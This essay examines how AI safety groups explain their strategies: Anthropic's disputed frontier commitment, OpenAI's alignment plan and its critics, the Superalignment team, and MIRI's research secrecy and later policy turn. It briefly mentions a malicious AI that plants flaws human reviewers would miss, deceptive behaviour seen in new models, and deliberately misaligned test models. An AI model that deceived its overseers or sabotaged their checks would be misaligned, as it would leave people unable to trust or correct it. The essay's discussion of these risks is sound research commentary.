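A similar problem arose on a larger scale in March 2024, when Anthropic released its Claude 3 models and announced that they set "new industry benchmarks". This surprised people who thought the company had promised not to push the frontier, meaning the most advanced capabilities of any AI system.

One of them was Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an investor in Anthropic, who had understood from Amodei that the company was committed to not meaningfully advancing the frontier with a launch. The pseudonymous writer Gwern then described coming away from a long talk with Amodei in late October 2022 with a similar impression, that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research but release only its second-best ones and wait for a competitor to move first. The first two generations of Claude seemed to fit that policy.

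One Anthropic employee, however, recalled trying to understand the company's strategy before joining and never getting the impression that it would hold back from advancing the state of the art. The approach at the time seemed "more amorphous" to the employee, and involved thinking carefully about releases and advancing capabilities for the sake of safety research. The employee added that by 2024 the company's published safety framework set out the limits. Defenders also argued that Claude 3 was barely ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4 on most tests, and behind one version of it on some, so Anthropic might not have broken even a promise not to meaningfully advance the frontier.

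The critics thought that even without an explicit promise, Anthropic had benefited if investors and recruits supported it because they believed it would hold back. One critic raised the question with several employees at a social event. Some said that holding back might have been a priority in practice a couple of years earlier but had never been a commitment. They agreed that Moskovitz's impression was odd, and the conversation moved on, which the critic later regretted.

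The same critic listed possible explanations, from Moskovitz and Gwern reading too much into what they heard to Amodei deliberately misleading them. The critic argued that even careless wording was serious when someone was raising huge sums to build a dangerous technology. Employees had said they found Amodei's answers to hard questions in internal meetings compelling, but the critic warned that Moskovitz and Gwern had presumably felt reassured too.

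Amodei probably described some intention to hold back releases in 2022, since two quite different people came away with much the same idea. The evidence does not show that he promised to do so. Another participant suggested that Anthropic had this intention but dropped it around the time ChatGPT intensified competition, which would explain most of what people remember. But nobody has produced a document, and according to the critic, Moskovitz's original remark is no longer online.

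A few sentences published in 2022 could have prevented most of this. They would have needed to give the intention, whether it was binding, and what would change it. Some people asked Anthropic for a statement of that kind in 2024. One defender agreed that it would be nice to have, but did not blame the company for staying quiet when people treated the information it did release so adversarially. (Its leaders have since been blunter about promises of a related kind: Futurism reported in February 2026 that Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, saw little sense in unilateral commitments to stop training models while competitors raced ahead.)

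### Accuracy, cost and access

The substitutes fail in different places, so an outsider can partly check one against another.

| Substitute | Accuracy | Cost | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of the field | Good on who is doing what, poor on why | About 75 hours for Thomas and Eli, and at least 140 for Arb Research | Anyone can read all of it |
| Interviews with staff | Good on what staff believe, weak on objections | Several people's time, for one group | The interviewer can ask follow-up questions, and readers get a summary |
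| Anonymous critique | Good at finding failures, but some claims are impossible to check | Much research and editing, and some lost goodwill | Anyone can read the verdict, but not all the evidence |
| Private assurance | Depends on memory and on what each listener wanted to hear | One conversation, then possibly years of dispute | Investors, friends and some recruits |

The earlier example of the probe team allowed three weeks of a senior researcher's time, about 120 hours, for a written account of its reasoning. An outsider needed around 100 hours to explain their disagreement with a single agenda. If two outsiders study the same group that closely, they will together spend more time than the group would have spent explaining itself, and they may still get its reasons wrong. But the group has no direct incentive to save them that time, because it would have to spend its own.

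Newcomers without contacts usually have only the surveys and whatever critiques exist. Arb Research acknowledges this limit and says its survey is partly meant to help people find out whom to ask "for actual information". A student can write to the researchers listed, but those who get the most letters are probably the least able to answer them all.

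## Does a public plan improve through criticism?

OpenAI published an alignment agenda in 2022, although the 2025 survey of the field recorded its public agenda as "None". Outsiders criticized the agenda in detail, one of its authors answered some of them, and OpenAI announced a revised version in 2023. Comparing the two versions makes it possible to check what the criticism changed.

*Our approach to alignment research* (2022), by Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, sets out OpenAI's plan for aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. OpenAI was already training models on human feedback. People rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. People preferred InstructGPT, a model trained this way, to one 100 times larger. But people cannot reliably rate work they do not understand,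 so OpenAI also planned to train models to help them. In one experiment, a model's criticisms helped people find 50% more flaws in summaries.

The most ambitious part of the plan was to build an AI system that could do alignment research faster and better than people, who would then mostly check its work. The authors thought it would be very hard to find an alignment method that works however capable AI becomes, so they wanted the system to take over the search. They argued that checking research is easier than producing it, and that the system would need human-level ability only in the relevant fields.

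They also wrote that OpenAI was investing too little in interpretability and in robustness, which means keeping a model's behaviour reliable under unusual or hostile conditions. They added that the hardest parts of alignment might have nothing to do with feedback, and that the least capable model that could help might already be too dangerous to use. The post contained results, projects, reasons and doubts, which is more than most groups publish, but it did not explain what OpenAI would do if one of the doubts turned out to be correct.

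### The challenge from MIRI

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI disagreed with OpenAI's plan but strongly supported its decision to publish it. Late in 2022 they challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to do the same, as their colleague Rob Bensinger explained in *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers*. Yudkowsky had the impression that neither company had a plan, even a secret one. Soares guessed that individual researchers had plans, or pieces of plans, that their companies had never agreed on.

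They did not expect everything to go according to plan, but they thought that writing a plan would force a company to put its crucial assumptions in one place, where people could notice if two of them conflicted. When new evidence changed one of those assumptions, staff could see what else they needed to revise. Outsiders could debate the plans, and companies might compete to have the most sensible one. If a company expected to settle some question later, its plan could branch depending on the answer.

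MIRI accepted that companies would blur some details of their plans. They could leave out insights that would help others build more capable systems, and be vague about good ideas that sound strange, because a short public explanation might permanently put people off them. (Luke Muehlhauser had worried about much the same thing at MIRI a decade earlier.) But the plan still had to be more concrete than building AGI first and trusting the company to be conscientious afterwards.

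Yudkowsky and Soares were also thinking of writing a critique of OpenAI's plan, and they challenged readers to make it unnecessary by writing their own critiques first. Yudkowsky asked readers to mark any point they had heard from someone at MIRI, partly as a check on deference.

In the discussion of Bensinger's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader asked why MIRI had not shown the companies a draft. Another participant objected that expecting this had doubled or tripled the effort of publishing posts about organisations and had kept people from saying important things. Bensinger added that people should see established researchers make mistakes in public and get corrected, and he promised to publicize any reply that proved MIRI wrong. A critic answered that MIRI's staff, unlike most readers, could easily contact the companies, and that flawed criticism from a famous group discourages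 less prominent people who disagree with it.

The critic had a good point about this post, because an email might have settled whether DeepMind had a plan. Critics of OpenAI didn't need to ask, because its reasoning was already public and anyone could quote a sentence and disagree with it.

### What the critics objected to

The most thorough reply to Bensinger came from a reader who spent about two hours on it and made 13 points. The reader first wanted to know who endorsed the plan. The reader doubted that OpenAI's leaders had adopted it as their strategy, because an AI that speeds up alignment research will probably speed up capabilities research too, and OpenAI would have made the situation worse if the plan failed. Without any inside knowledge, the reader guessed that the plan belonged only to the alignment team, which had no power over the rest of the company and was making the best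 of research that would happen anyway.

The reader complained generally that OpenAI had no way to notice if its assumptions were false. For example, learning by trial and error works only if the early failures are obvious and people survive them. Using each model to help align the next works only if OpenAI can hold back the next one until that work is finished, and the reader saw no procedure for doing so. The reader wanted OpenAI to state its assumptions, publish predictions that would test them, and set up a system for changing course.

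The reader also called the plan "just a meta-plan". In the reader's paraphrase, OpenAI did not know how to solve alignment, so it would build an AI to make people smarter and then try again. This is fairly accurate but not a fatal objection, since any research programme leaves the discoveries for later. A related and more serious objection was that OpenAI had called interpretability and robustness important, but the reader could not find a step that would fail without them. The reader compared this to a proof that never uses one of the theorem's assumptions, which usually means something is wrong with the proof.

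The critic sorted the points by origin, as Yudkowsky had asked. Three seemed original and three came more or less directly from MIRI. Despite trying hard to think independently, the critic could not tell whether the other seven were original. Another reader pointed out that one of the critic's arguments did not follow, and the critic agreed that it was false as written.

Other readers were more sympathetic. One, in *My thoughts on OpenAI's alignment plan*, thought aligned AI assistants were a reasonable goal that OpenAI was well placed to pursue, but said the plan did not cover how humanity would decide what future it wants and use AI to achieve it. In the comments on *OpenAI's alignment plans*, the LessWrong copy of the plan, an OpenAI employee was unsure the approach would work in the worst case and hoped the company could find "a more robust plan".

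When someone also asked what MIRI's own plan was, Bensinger answered, "we don't currently have one". He thought that plans were crucial for organisations trying to build AGI, which MIRI was not doing. MIRI was helping to fund any neglected idea with "a tiny scrap of hope", and would put everything it had into one with significant hope. It had done that with its research from 2017 to 2020, before concluding that progress was too slow. One reader objected that MIRI did want somebody to build a Friendly AI eventually. Still, Bensinger's answer explained what MIRI was doing, what would make it commit to a direction and what had made it give one up, so a newcomer could learn more from it than from MIRI's 2011 strategic plan.

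### Leike's defence

Leike thanked the critics, asked for more criticism, and wrote a much longer argument for the plan, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He explained there that some of his optimism came from results that surprised him. When he started training models on human feedback, he thought it reasonably likely that it wouldn't really work.

Leike also gave evidence that research is easier to check than to produce. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, typically takes more than 1,000 hours, while four reviews might take 12 hours in total. Yet separate committees agree on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. Leike admitted that this does not prove the same is true of alignment research. The agreement rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because two committees can agree and both be wrong, and researchers submitting to conferences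 are rarely trying to hide something dangerous. He acknowledged the second problem, giving the example of a malicious AI that plants a flaw human checkers would not know to look for.

Critics objected that AI assistants would speed up capabilities research. Leike replied that others were going to automate machine-learning research anyway. Once they had, he argued, a company could improve its alignment work by spending more computing power on it, which is easier than asking people to drop research they find exciting. Leike had named this problem as a main downside of the approach in a March 2022 post, before the critics raised it. Another reader quotes that post in *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, but found his response to the problem confusing.

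Leike said more in response to readers of *[Link] Why I'm optimistic about OpenAI's alignment approach*, a LessWrong discussion of the defence. One asked whether the plan required AI to do philosophy, for instance to work out when an AI should defer to its user on an ethical question. Leike acknowledged that he was less optimistic about this, because a persuasive manifesto is harder to refute than a false claim about mathematics. But he doubted that preventing the worst outcomes would require solving many new philosophical problems. The reader replied that even a few could be a big problem, and suggested training AI on every necessary kind of reasoning at the same time, so that researchers would find out early if philosophy was lagging.

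A second reader distinguished doing alignment research from assisting it, and pointed out that Google Docs assists alignment research and nobody is afraid of it. If OpenAI expected AI to make researchers 20% more productive, the reader argued, that was plausible and welcome but hardly a plan for solving alignment. If it expected AI to do the research, the AI might need the goal-directed planning that makes a system dangerous. Leike accepted that the question could be how much of this planning an AI would need in order to do 95% or 99% of the work. They still disagreed about the answer, but they had found a question that experiments might help to settle.

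### How DeepMind and Anthropic answered

Both companies published something in March 2023. Victoria Krakovna and Rohin Shah posted high-level thoughts on the strategy of DeepMind's alignment team, which was to steer training towards aligned models and away from misaligned ones. They described the team's strategy, not the whole company's, which is consistent with Soares's guess that there was no agreed plan.

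Anthropic published the company-wide statement, *Core views on AI safety*, in 2023. Its motto had been "show, don't tell", and it had mostly published research without explaining the strategy behind it. Anthropic wrote that growing public awareness of AI made this a good time to explain itself. It did not mention MIRI's challenge, so the challenge may have had nothing to do with the decision to publish.

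Anthropic did not know how hard alignment would be, so it described three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing methods are largely sufficient, and Anthropic's alignment work mostly helps people get the benefits of AI sooner. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is plausible but a large research effort can prevent it, and Anthropic's job is to find and spread safe training methods. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system much more capable than people. Anthropic would then gather evidence that safety methods cannot work and try to persuade the world to stop building such systems.

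This is close to the branching plan Bensinger had asked for, and it explains one research direction well. Anthropic pointed out that a pessimistic scenario might look like an optimistic one until AI became very powerful. Like the hypothetical probe team, it doubted that behavioural tests could distinguish the two, so it was making a "big, risky bet" on interpretability.

Anthropic's plan depends on which scenario turns out to be true. Anthropic wrote that signs of a pessimistic scenario might be sudden and hard to spot, and that people should assume they could be in one until they had enough evidence otherwise. But it did not say what evidence would be enough or which failures would lead it to warn others.

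Anthropic defended its loose approach with the phrase "planning is indispensable, but plans are useless". It treated its research plans as short-term bets that it expected to change as it learned more. That is sensible for experiments, but it only partly answers MIRI, because MIRI never expected plans to survive unchanged. A company can change direction every six months and still publish its assumptions and the results that led it to change its bets.

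*Core views* explained why Anthropic thought it needed the most advanced models, a question that staff interviews had left open. The company's reasons were that some dangers might appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. The paper was less clear about when the company would hold a model back. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research before releasing it, but it gave no rule for later models. This is partly why people could still disagree a year later about what the company had promised.

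### What changed in OpenAI's plan

OpenAI published its new version, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), in July 2023. The company announced a team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and promised the team 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured so far. The team would try to solve the alignment of superintelligence, AI much smarter than people, within four years. The main goal was still an AI that could do alignment research, now at roughly human level. In the AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike said he especially wanted to hire machine-learning researchers who had not worked much on alignment. In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* (2023), Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the money and attention but was "deeply, deeply skeptical" of the plan, because he could not see how it made the hard parts of the problem easier.

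The table compares some of the objections from 2022 with OpenAI's position at the end of 2023.

| Objection | Position by the end of 2023 |
|---|---|
| Interpretability and robustness have no clear role | Researchers would use both to check whether a trained model is aligned |
| OpenAI would not notice a false assumption | The team would train misaligned models on purpose to see whether its methods caught them |
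| The research may depend on hard philosophy | The team assumed that it could leave such questions until later |
| AI assistants will also speed up capabilities research | Leike expected this to happen anyway |
| OpenAI has not explained what happens after alignment succeeds | OpenAI was discussing the wider social problems with other experts |

OpenAI had admitted to neglecting interpretability and robustness before anyone replied, so the critics may not deserve credit for the new role of either. The plan to train misaligned models is closer to what the critic who made the 13 points wanted. It would test whether the team's methods can catch a bad model, but not whether OpenAI would delay the next model if those methods failed.

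The largest addition to the plan went against Leike's earlier advice. In December 2022 Leike had written that researchers should try hard not to rely on generalization, which here means hoping that a model trained on tasks people can check will also behave well on tasks they can't. By July 2023 generalization was part of the plan, and in December the team published a method based on it. The researchers trained a strong model on the imperfect answers of a weaker model, which stood in for future human supervisors, to see whether the strong model would do better than the weaker one.

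In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Leike (2023) credited this idea to his colleague Collin Burns and wrote that he probably would not have thought of it himself. He still disliked taking a "leap of faith" on tasks that nobody can check, and suggested using the method to test the results of other methods. So a colleague with a promising experiment changed the plan more visibly than any of the outside critics did.

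The critics may have had more influence on how the team explained itself. Its paper on the new method listed the assumptions behind the alignment plan, much as the critic who wrote the 13 points had requested. One assumption, which Leike had first stated in a comment, was that hard philosophical questions about human values could wait until the team had aligned its AI researcher well enough to avoid catastrophe. In a comment on *OpenAI Superalignment weak to strong generalization*, the reader who had pressed Leike about philosophy quoted this assumption and linked to the earlier exchange with Leike. The reader was not reassured, and asked how anyone would know whether the AI had got the philosophy right. The exchange may have prompted the team to include the assumption in its paper, but the only evidence is that the paper came later.

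OpenAI also paid outsiders to work on the problem. In *Weak-to-strong generalization*, Burns, Leike and colleagues announced $10 million in grants for graduate students, academics and other researchers, and released code so that people could start experimenting immediately. A newcomer could now get the reasoning, the assumptions, the tools and possibly funding, all from OpenAI.

Five months later, in May 2024, Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI, and the company disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. The research plan had lost the company's support without anyone having refuted it. The reader who wrote the 13 points had suspected this weakness when asking who endorsed the plan. Another reader had asked Leike in 2022 how well OpenAI's leaders understood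 the risks of the approach, and his reply dealt only with philosophy. He may not have been free to answer, since an employee can defend a research argument in public much more easily than they can discuss whether their employer means to keep its promises.

Leike moved to Anthropic and kept the same goal. In January 2026, his *Alignment is not solved* described an automated alignment researcher as "in sight". Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code and reading most of the transcripts in which researchers look for bad behaviour. This counts against critics who expected AI to become too dangerous before it became useful for alignment research. It doesn't settle their main worry, about systems whose work people can no longer understand, and Leike agreed that this problem was still unsolved. His team had also spent much of 2025 on difficult tasks with no clear right answer, and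 he reported little progress. He counted alignment research itself among these tasks, and hoped to get round the problem by concentrating on the parts of the research that people can measure.

Leike also revealed that early in 2025 he had been "getting pretty nervous" about deceptive behaviour in new models and had written a memo about it for Anthropic's staff. He described the memo only after later models had behaved better and he had decided it "didn't age well". A newcomer choosing a project at the time would have benefited from knowing about his worry, even though it turned out to be exaggerated.

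### A plan for short timelines

Two years after MIRI's challenge, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research was still asking for detailed public plans in *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025). He thought it plausible that by 2027 AI could replace a top researcher at a leading AI company. He knew of a few people who had posted ideas for that situation, including Sam Bowman's checklist and Holden Karnofsky's list, but he worried that so little detail was public. He called his own post "low-effort" and mostly wanted to hear what other people thought, although eight colleagues and friends had commented on it before he published it.

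One reply to Hobbhahn praised the post and noted that it assumes governments will not react in time and companies will have to manage the danger themselves. The commenter found this plausible, but pointed out that a plan built on it leaves out work that might get the US government involved or help it act well. The commenter suggested describing it as a plan for the case in which governments stay out and technical tools are the main ones available. With that label, newcomers interested in policy would not conclude from the plan that they had nothing useful to do.

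## Why did MIRI stop publishing by default, and what followed?

MIRI stopped publishing most of its own research four years before it challenged AI companies to publish their plans. In November 2018 its executive director, Nate Soares, announced a policy he called "nondisclosed-by-default", under which MIRI would usually release a result only if it expected a specific safety benefit. Soares (2018) explained the policy in a long post written with help from several colleagues.

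In Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, called the experiment useful "if only so that it generates data for the community" about the consequences. OpenAI had its own interest in the results, since its charter predicted that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less too.

### What MIRI was working on

Developers train almost all modern AI systems by gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model to reduce its errors. It works well, but nobody fully understands the models it produces. In 2017 MIRI began looking for a different foundation for AI, one that would let people understand and direct a system from the start. Its researchers tested their ideas by writing software, much of it in Haskell. Soares called this "blue sky" research and guessed that most outsiders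 would see no practical use in it.

The goal was what MIRI calls deconfusion, which means learning to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. Soares gave the example of infinity. At ten he could not think about it coherently, and neither could the best mathematicians of 1700. By twenty he could, because he had learned the concepts that later mathematicians worked out. MIRI hoped to do the same for ideas such as "aiming" a powerful AI at a chosen task.

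### Soares's reasons

Soares thought advanced AI would probably cause a catastrophe if people built it before they understood it, so he was in a hurry and didn't want researchers to spend time explaining half-formed ideas instead of developing new ones. He compared MIRI's work to the journals of Michael Faraday, who wrote hundreds of pages of notes on electricity and magnetism that James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. Most scientists could skip the journals and wait for the equations. Similarly, ordinary machine-learning researchers had no use for logical induction, MIRI's theory of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements.

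This is a good argument against spending months on polished papers, but a weaker one against releasing rough notes, which take little effort to post. Donald Hobson suggested releasing such notes, once MIRI was confident a topic was safe, in a comment on Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), the LessWrong post that linked to the announcement. He thought dedicated readers would get through any scraps.

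Soares also worried that MIRI's insights might speed up capabilities research, and he used two branches of mathematics to show why this was hard to predict. Interval arithmetic calculates an upper and a lower bound for each answer, so a programmer knows how large the error could be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so a safety group could publish something like it without much worry. Probability theory cannot recognise a picture of a cat by itself, but it was central to the discovery of the methods that can. Soares could not tell whether MIRI's results would be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory, and thought it might take years to find out. He conceded that the danger was smaller if existing methods were already close to human-level AI, because MIRI's ideas would then have little time to influence anyone, but he did not want a policy that was safe only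 in that case.

The worry about capabilities affected how people thought as well as what they published. According to Soares, researchers shied away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet considered, and these may have included most of the ideas MIRI was looking for. At MIRI retreats where everyone agreed that nothing would leave the room, people reported thinking more freely. The new policy would let researchers tell colleagues about an idea first and decide later whether it was safe to release. The evidence for this benefit is the researchers' own impressions, including Soares's, and he did not compare what the open and closed groups had produced. Still, one LessWrong commenter recognised the problem from biosecurity, where people also avoid discussing certain dangers in public, and agreed that separating what you think about from what you discuss has a real drawback.

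Finally, Soares thought people concentrate better when they are not imagining how their work will look to outsiders, although he did not consider this a major reason on its own. Ben Pace, another reader on LessWrong, found this argument more convincing than Soares did. He quoted the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who said that three years of working alone had given him confidence in his own judgement. But Pace thought that closing research by default was a very bad way to build a field.

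### What the announcement left out

Most of these reasons apply to results and only weakly to research strategy. MIRI could explain why it wanted an alternative to gradient descent without describing one, and Soares did so at length. But he warned that he was conveying what he believed about the policy "but not necessarily why", and that he was not trying to write an argument that would persuade any rational person in his position. In a footnote he added that he and other senior staff had never been particularly good at explaining what they were doing and why, and that they would now stop making it a priority to try.

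Soares had often met people who had tried to infer the motives behind MIRI's papers and deeply misunderstood them. He concluded that these readers weren't getting much out of his writing, so they would lose little if he stopped. He could equally have concluded that they needed a plainer account. He apologised that his papers for academic publication explained badly what had confused him beforehand.

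Soares also mentioned that many people at MIRI had "long-term models of what sorts of short-term feats indicate progress", but he did not list the feats. A list, if it gave nothing dangerous away, would have let donors and prospective staff ask each year how many feats MIRI had achieved, without needing to see the research. Instead, he offered a forecast, writing that "none of us expect this research to die soon".

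### Recruiting, collaboration and feedback

Soares conceded that under the new policy MIRI would find it harder to recruit, do less to speed up other people's research, get less feedback, find it harder to raise money, and have the social and practical overhead of keeping secrets. He planned to work hard on recruiting and was not very worried about the effect on other people's research. He expected MIRI to feel the full effect of the other three.

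MIRI recruited through personal contact, including summer fellowships and four-and-a-half-day workshops for computer scientists. Secrecy limited this approach. When Shlegeris invited questions from the public in *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, he had to warn people that he could not answer many of them. MIRI still came close to the target it set at the end of 2017, which was to add about ten researchers in two years. By December 2019 it had added eight, and a ninth was about to start. Some of the damage might have taken longer to appear because, as Hobson pointed out, a student who might join in five years prepares by reading what MIRI publishes now.

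MIRI also made exceptions. Evan Hubinger, who arrived after an internship at OpenAI, agreed with MIRI that his research would stay public by default because he strongly believed in collaborating with other safety and machine-learning researchers. In a reply to Hubinger, one defender of the policy said that if everyone involved in a project thought it should obviously be public, they could publish it without any bureaucracy. The policy was meant to spare people from deciding too early whether their work should be public. In another reply, a commenter recalled warning a friend that people who accept the wrong secret may find it too much effort to talk to outsiders at all, and may be unable to give the true reasons for their beliefs.

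These exceptions made MIRI's public work a misleading guide for newcomers trying to learn which research it considered most promising. In 2020 MIRI released substantial mathematical research on agency and on reasoning under uncertainty, along with Hubinger's comparison of 11 proposals for building safe AI. But MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) says that the public work was generally "unrepresentative of our research as a whole".

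The harm to outside researchers is harder to measure. One reader on LessWrong was planning a dissertation on closely related problems and expected to be frustrated if it duplicated insights that MIRI already had, but still understood the decision and thought it might be beneficial. Another reader saw some value in separate teams, noting that NASA has had three teams write the same software independently and settled disagreements between the versions by majority vote, because the teams are unlikely to make the same mistake. A closed group may waste effort by duplicating work, but it is also less likely to lead others to repeat its mistakes.

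The same reader's feedback on the announcement was that MIRI caused unnecessary confusion by using the word "optimization" both for finding the best value of a mathematical function and for an agent changing the world to suit its preferences. Optimization was one of the concepts Soares had admitted to being confused about. Someone else doubted that any alternative to today's neural networks could be simple, because recognising a cat is a complicated task however you do it. Both comments responded to the general ideas in the post, and without technical details, outsiders could not take the second objection much further.

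### How donors judged work they could not read

For several years, one reviewer compared AI safety organisations for small donors by weighing what each had published against what it had spent. In 2018 this method stopped working for MIRI, which published almost nothing that year. The reviewer had donated to MIRI for many years and considered its work groundbreaking, but decided not to give again because they could not do so "in good faith" without more disclosure. MIRI's large budget and reserves were a further reason. The reviewer encoded this verdict in a simple cipher so that readers could reach their own conclusions first.

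The reviewer sympathised with MIRI's problem. Donors who refuse to pay for secret research tempt groups to reveal dangerous information to get funding, but donors who fund anyone who says "trust me, it's very important and has to be secret" will attract charlatans. A group may also be silent because it has produced nothing worth publishing, or because it enjoys feeling it has exciting secrets. The reviewer thought MIRI's researchers were intelligent and probably sincere, but noted that talented people have often spent years in isolation on something pointless.

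One possible solution was for a large donor to read the secret work and vouch for it to everyone else, but the reviewer had not heard of MIRI having such an arrangement. MIRI's staff spoke generously with the reviewer in private, which helped the reviewer more than it helped other donors. Another participant in the discussion was less concerned about abuse, because MIRI had gone from obscurity to producing results that academics recognised. Such a record is a fair reason to trust a group for a while, but it becomes more dated each year the group publishes little.

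In 2019 MIRI admitted that its progress had been slower than it expected. The reviewer gave this little weight because they thought differences in how organisations rate themselves mostly reflect how optimistic they are or how eagerly they promote themselves. The admission was an early sign of serious trouble, but a donor who had never seen the work could not distinguish it from ordinary modesty.

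MIRI still had enough money to double its spending, from about $3.75 million in 2018 to $7.5 million in 2020. Open Philanthropy gave $4.38 million of the roughly $6.4 million in support that MIRI listed for 2020. By late 2021, MIRI had around $30 million in cash and pledges, partly because of large cryptocurrency donations. It might have raised even more if it had kept publishing by default, but Soares's expectation about funding seems to have come true mainly for donors who relied on published work, and MIRI could manage without many of them.

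### Secrecy among colleagues

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, described a different drawback in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021). (CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, is a closely connected training organisation.) She recalled that MIRI became very secretive once its leaders came to believe that human-level AI might arrive soon. It told her and other researchers not to ask each other what they were working on, because the question might force someone with a secret project to reveal that they had one. Instead, they were supposed to describe their projects to an executive, who would connect people with similar interests.

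Someone also discouraged Taylor from writing a blog post about when human-level AI might arrive, on the grounds that serious public discussion would make it arrive sooner. That restriction applied to a belief behind MIRI's strategy rather than a technical result. It also made the secrecy itself hard to discuss. Taylor argued that people who cannot talk about the limits on their speech do not have freedom of speech.

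One participant called this kind of internal secrecy "nuts", since MIRI's staff could presumably be trusted to understand the dangers. Another suggested letting people say that they were working on something secret without saying what it was, which would have protected the projects equally well. This second participant suspected that the real purpose of the existing rule was to control staff by isolating them. That is possible, but frightened people often write clumsy rules, so a clumsy rule is weak evidence of a bad motive.

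Taylor's post also described a severe mental health crisis in 2017, and much of the argument that followed was about its causes. The writer Scott Alexander said she had left out important information, and Yudkowsky agreed that the omission was serious. Taylor answered them in a second post, *Occupational Infohazards*, where she noted that readers' votes had turned sharply against her original account after Alexander's comment. The dispute about her health does not show that she was wrong about the rule on asking colleagues, although it may have led some readers to dismiss what she said about both.

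Taylor's account covers the period before the 2018 announcement, so it cannot show how the announced policy affected staff. On paper, that policy was the opposite of what Taylor described, because Soares wanted people to share ideas freely with colleagues before worrying about the public. He may have learned from 2017, or the older rule may have survived for the most sensitive projects. Looking back later on their time at MIRI, one researcher still thought some work should be secret, but said the experience had left them with "a somewhat burned-out feeling".

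### The end of the 2017 research directions

In December 2020, two years after predicting that the research would not end soon, Soares reported that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort, because it was moving too slowly given how soon they thought human-level AI might come. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project, and others began looking for something new. A year later, most of the engineers had left.

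Soares did not know whether the team had carried out the work badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. MIRI was unusually frank in publishing this. The explanation would matter to a newcomer, who could try again if the team had made avoidable mistakes but should not if the theory was wrong. However, the update described the project only in general terms, so outsiders could not examine what MIRI had tried and help work out which explanation was correct.

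Some readers misunderstood even the general message. One thought most of MIRI's effort was going into something totally new. MIRI had to explain that it was scaling back only the directions it had started in 2017, and was still working on the older mathematical research it was known for. The donors' reviewer barely changed their opinion of MIRI when the secret work failed, because they had given MIRI little credit for it in the first place.

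### Would the research have failed in the open?

The research might well have failed even if MIRI had published it. Ambitious research often fails, and MIRI's leaders were just as pessimistic about most of the alignment proposals that other groups had published. Soares's three explanations for the failure do not include secrecy, but a lack of outside criticism could have contributed to mistakes in the theory or in how the team tested it.

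Openness might at least have led MIRI to drop its 2017 research directions sooner. MIRI spent about $17 million on all its activities from 2018 to 2020. If half of that went to the 2017 directions, and outside criticism had persuaded MIRI to drop them six months earlier, it would have saved about $1.4 million and half a year of its researchers' time. Both assumptions are guesses. Publishing would have used up some of the time saved, and MIRI was used to outsiders thinking its whole outlook was wrong, so it might not have listened.

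Any benefits of secrecy are even harder to see, because only MIRI would know if the policy had kept a dangerous insight from people building more powerful AI. The data Clark hoped for therefore came mostly from the drawbacks outsiders could observe, such as a lost donor and a set of public papers that misrepresented MIRI's priorities. MIRI could have reduced some of these drawbacks without releasing any results, for instance by publishing in 2018 what it would count as progress and reporting against those criteria each year.

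### The turn to policy and the public

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan. It also published much more about its views, including long written debates between Yudkowsky and researchers who disagreed with him. In 2024 Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, so it planned to press governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people.

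MIRI had changed its mind because it had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution soon enough, and because it was pleasantly surprised by how the public and politicians reacted when they heard about the danger. An article by Yudkowsky in *TIME* was the most-visited page on the magazine's website for a week. The majority leader opened a US Senate forum by asking the guests, including Bourgon, how likely AI was to cause a doomsday.

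In 2018 Soares treated explanation as a distraction from MIRI's work and was content to leave outreach to others. Explanation became MIRI's main work under its new theory of change, so the 2024 update was more open about the organization's history and disagreements. Bourgon recalled that MIRI originally aimed to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because Yudkowsky assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality, and that Yudkowsky later decided this was completely wrong. The update also included a dissent from a colleague who thought MIRI should keep a substantial focus on research, particularly technical work that could support regulation.

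By late 2024 MIRI had hired more communications staff and was doing some work in Washington, within the limits US law places on charities. A member of the communications team said MIRI had looked quieter from outside because the shift had taken up much of the year. Most of MIRI's communications effort was going into longer-lasting projects that it had not yet announced.

Many readers welcomed the new strategy, but one predicted that it would do more harm than good, because MIRI would discourage people from technical research without influencing politics. There is a real danger of people following MIRI's judgment instead of their own, because MIRI is famous and was dismissing a whole kind of work. But if it had kept its pessimism private, people would have continued applying to do research that MIRI no longer expected to finish in time.

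## What can a group lose by publishing its strategy?

MIRI closed its research mainly to protect its results. A group that publishes only its reasons can still draw attention to a dangerous idea, help an attacker, use up its senior researchers' time, offend people it depends on, or tie itself to a plan it later regrets. It can also produce a document that reassures people without affecting what the group does. Leaving out technical details avoids some of these problems, but others come from the reasons themselves.

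### Beliefs that point to dangerous ideas

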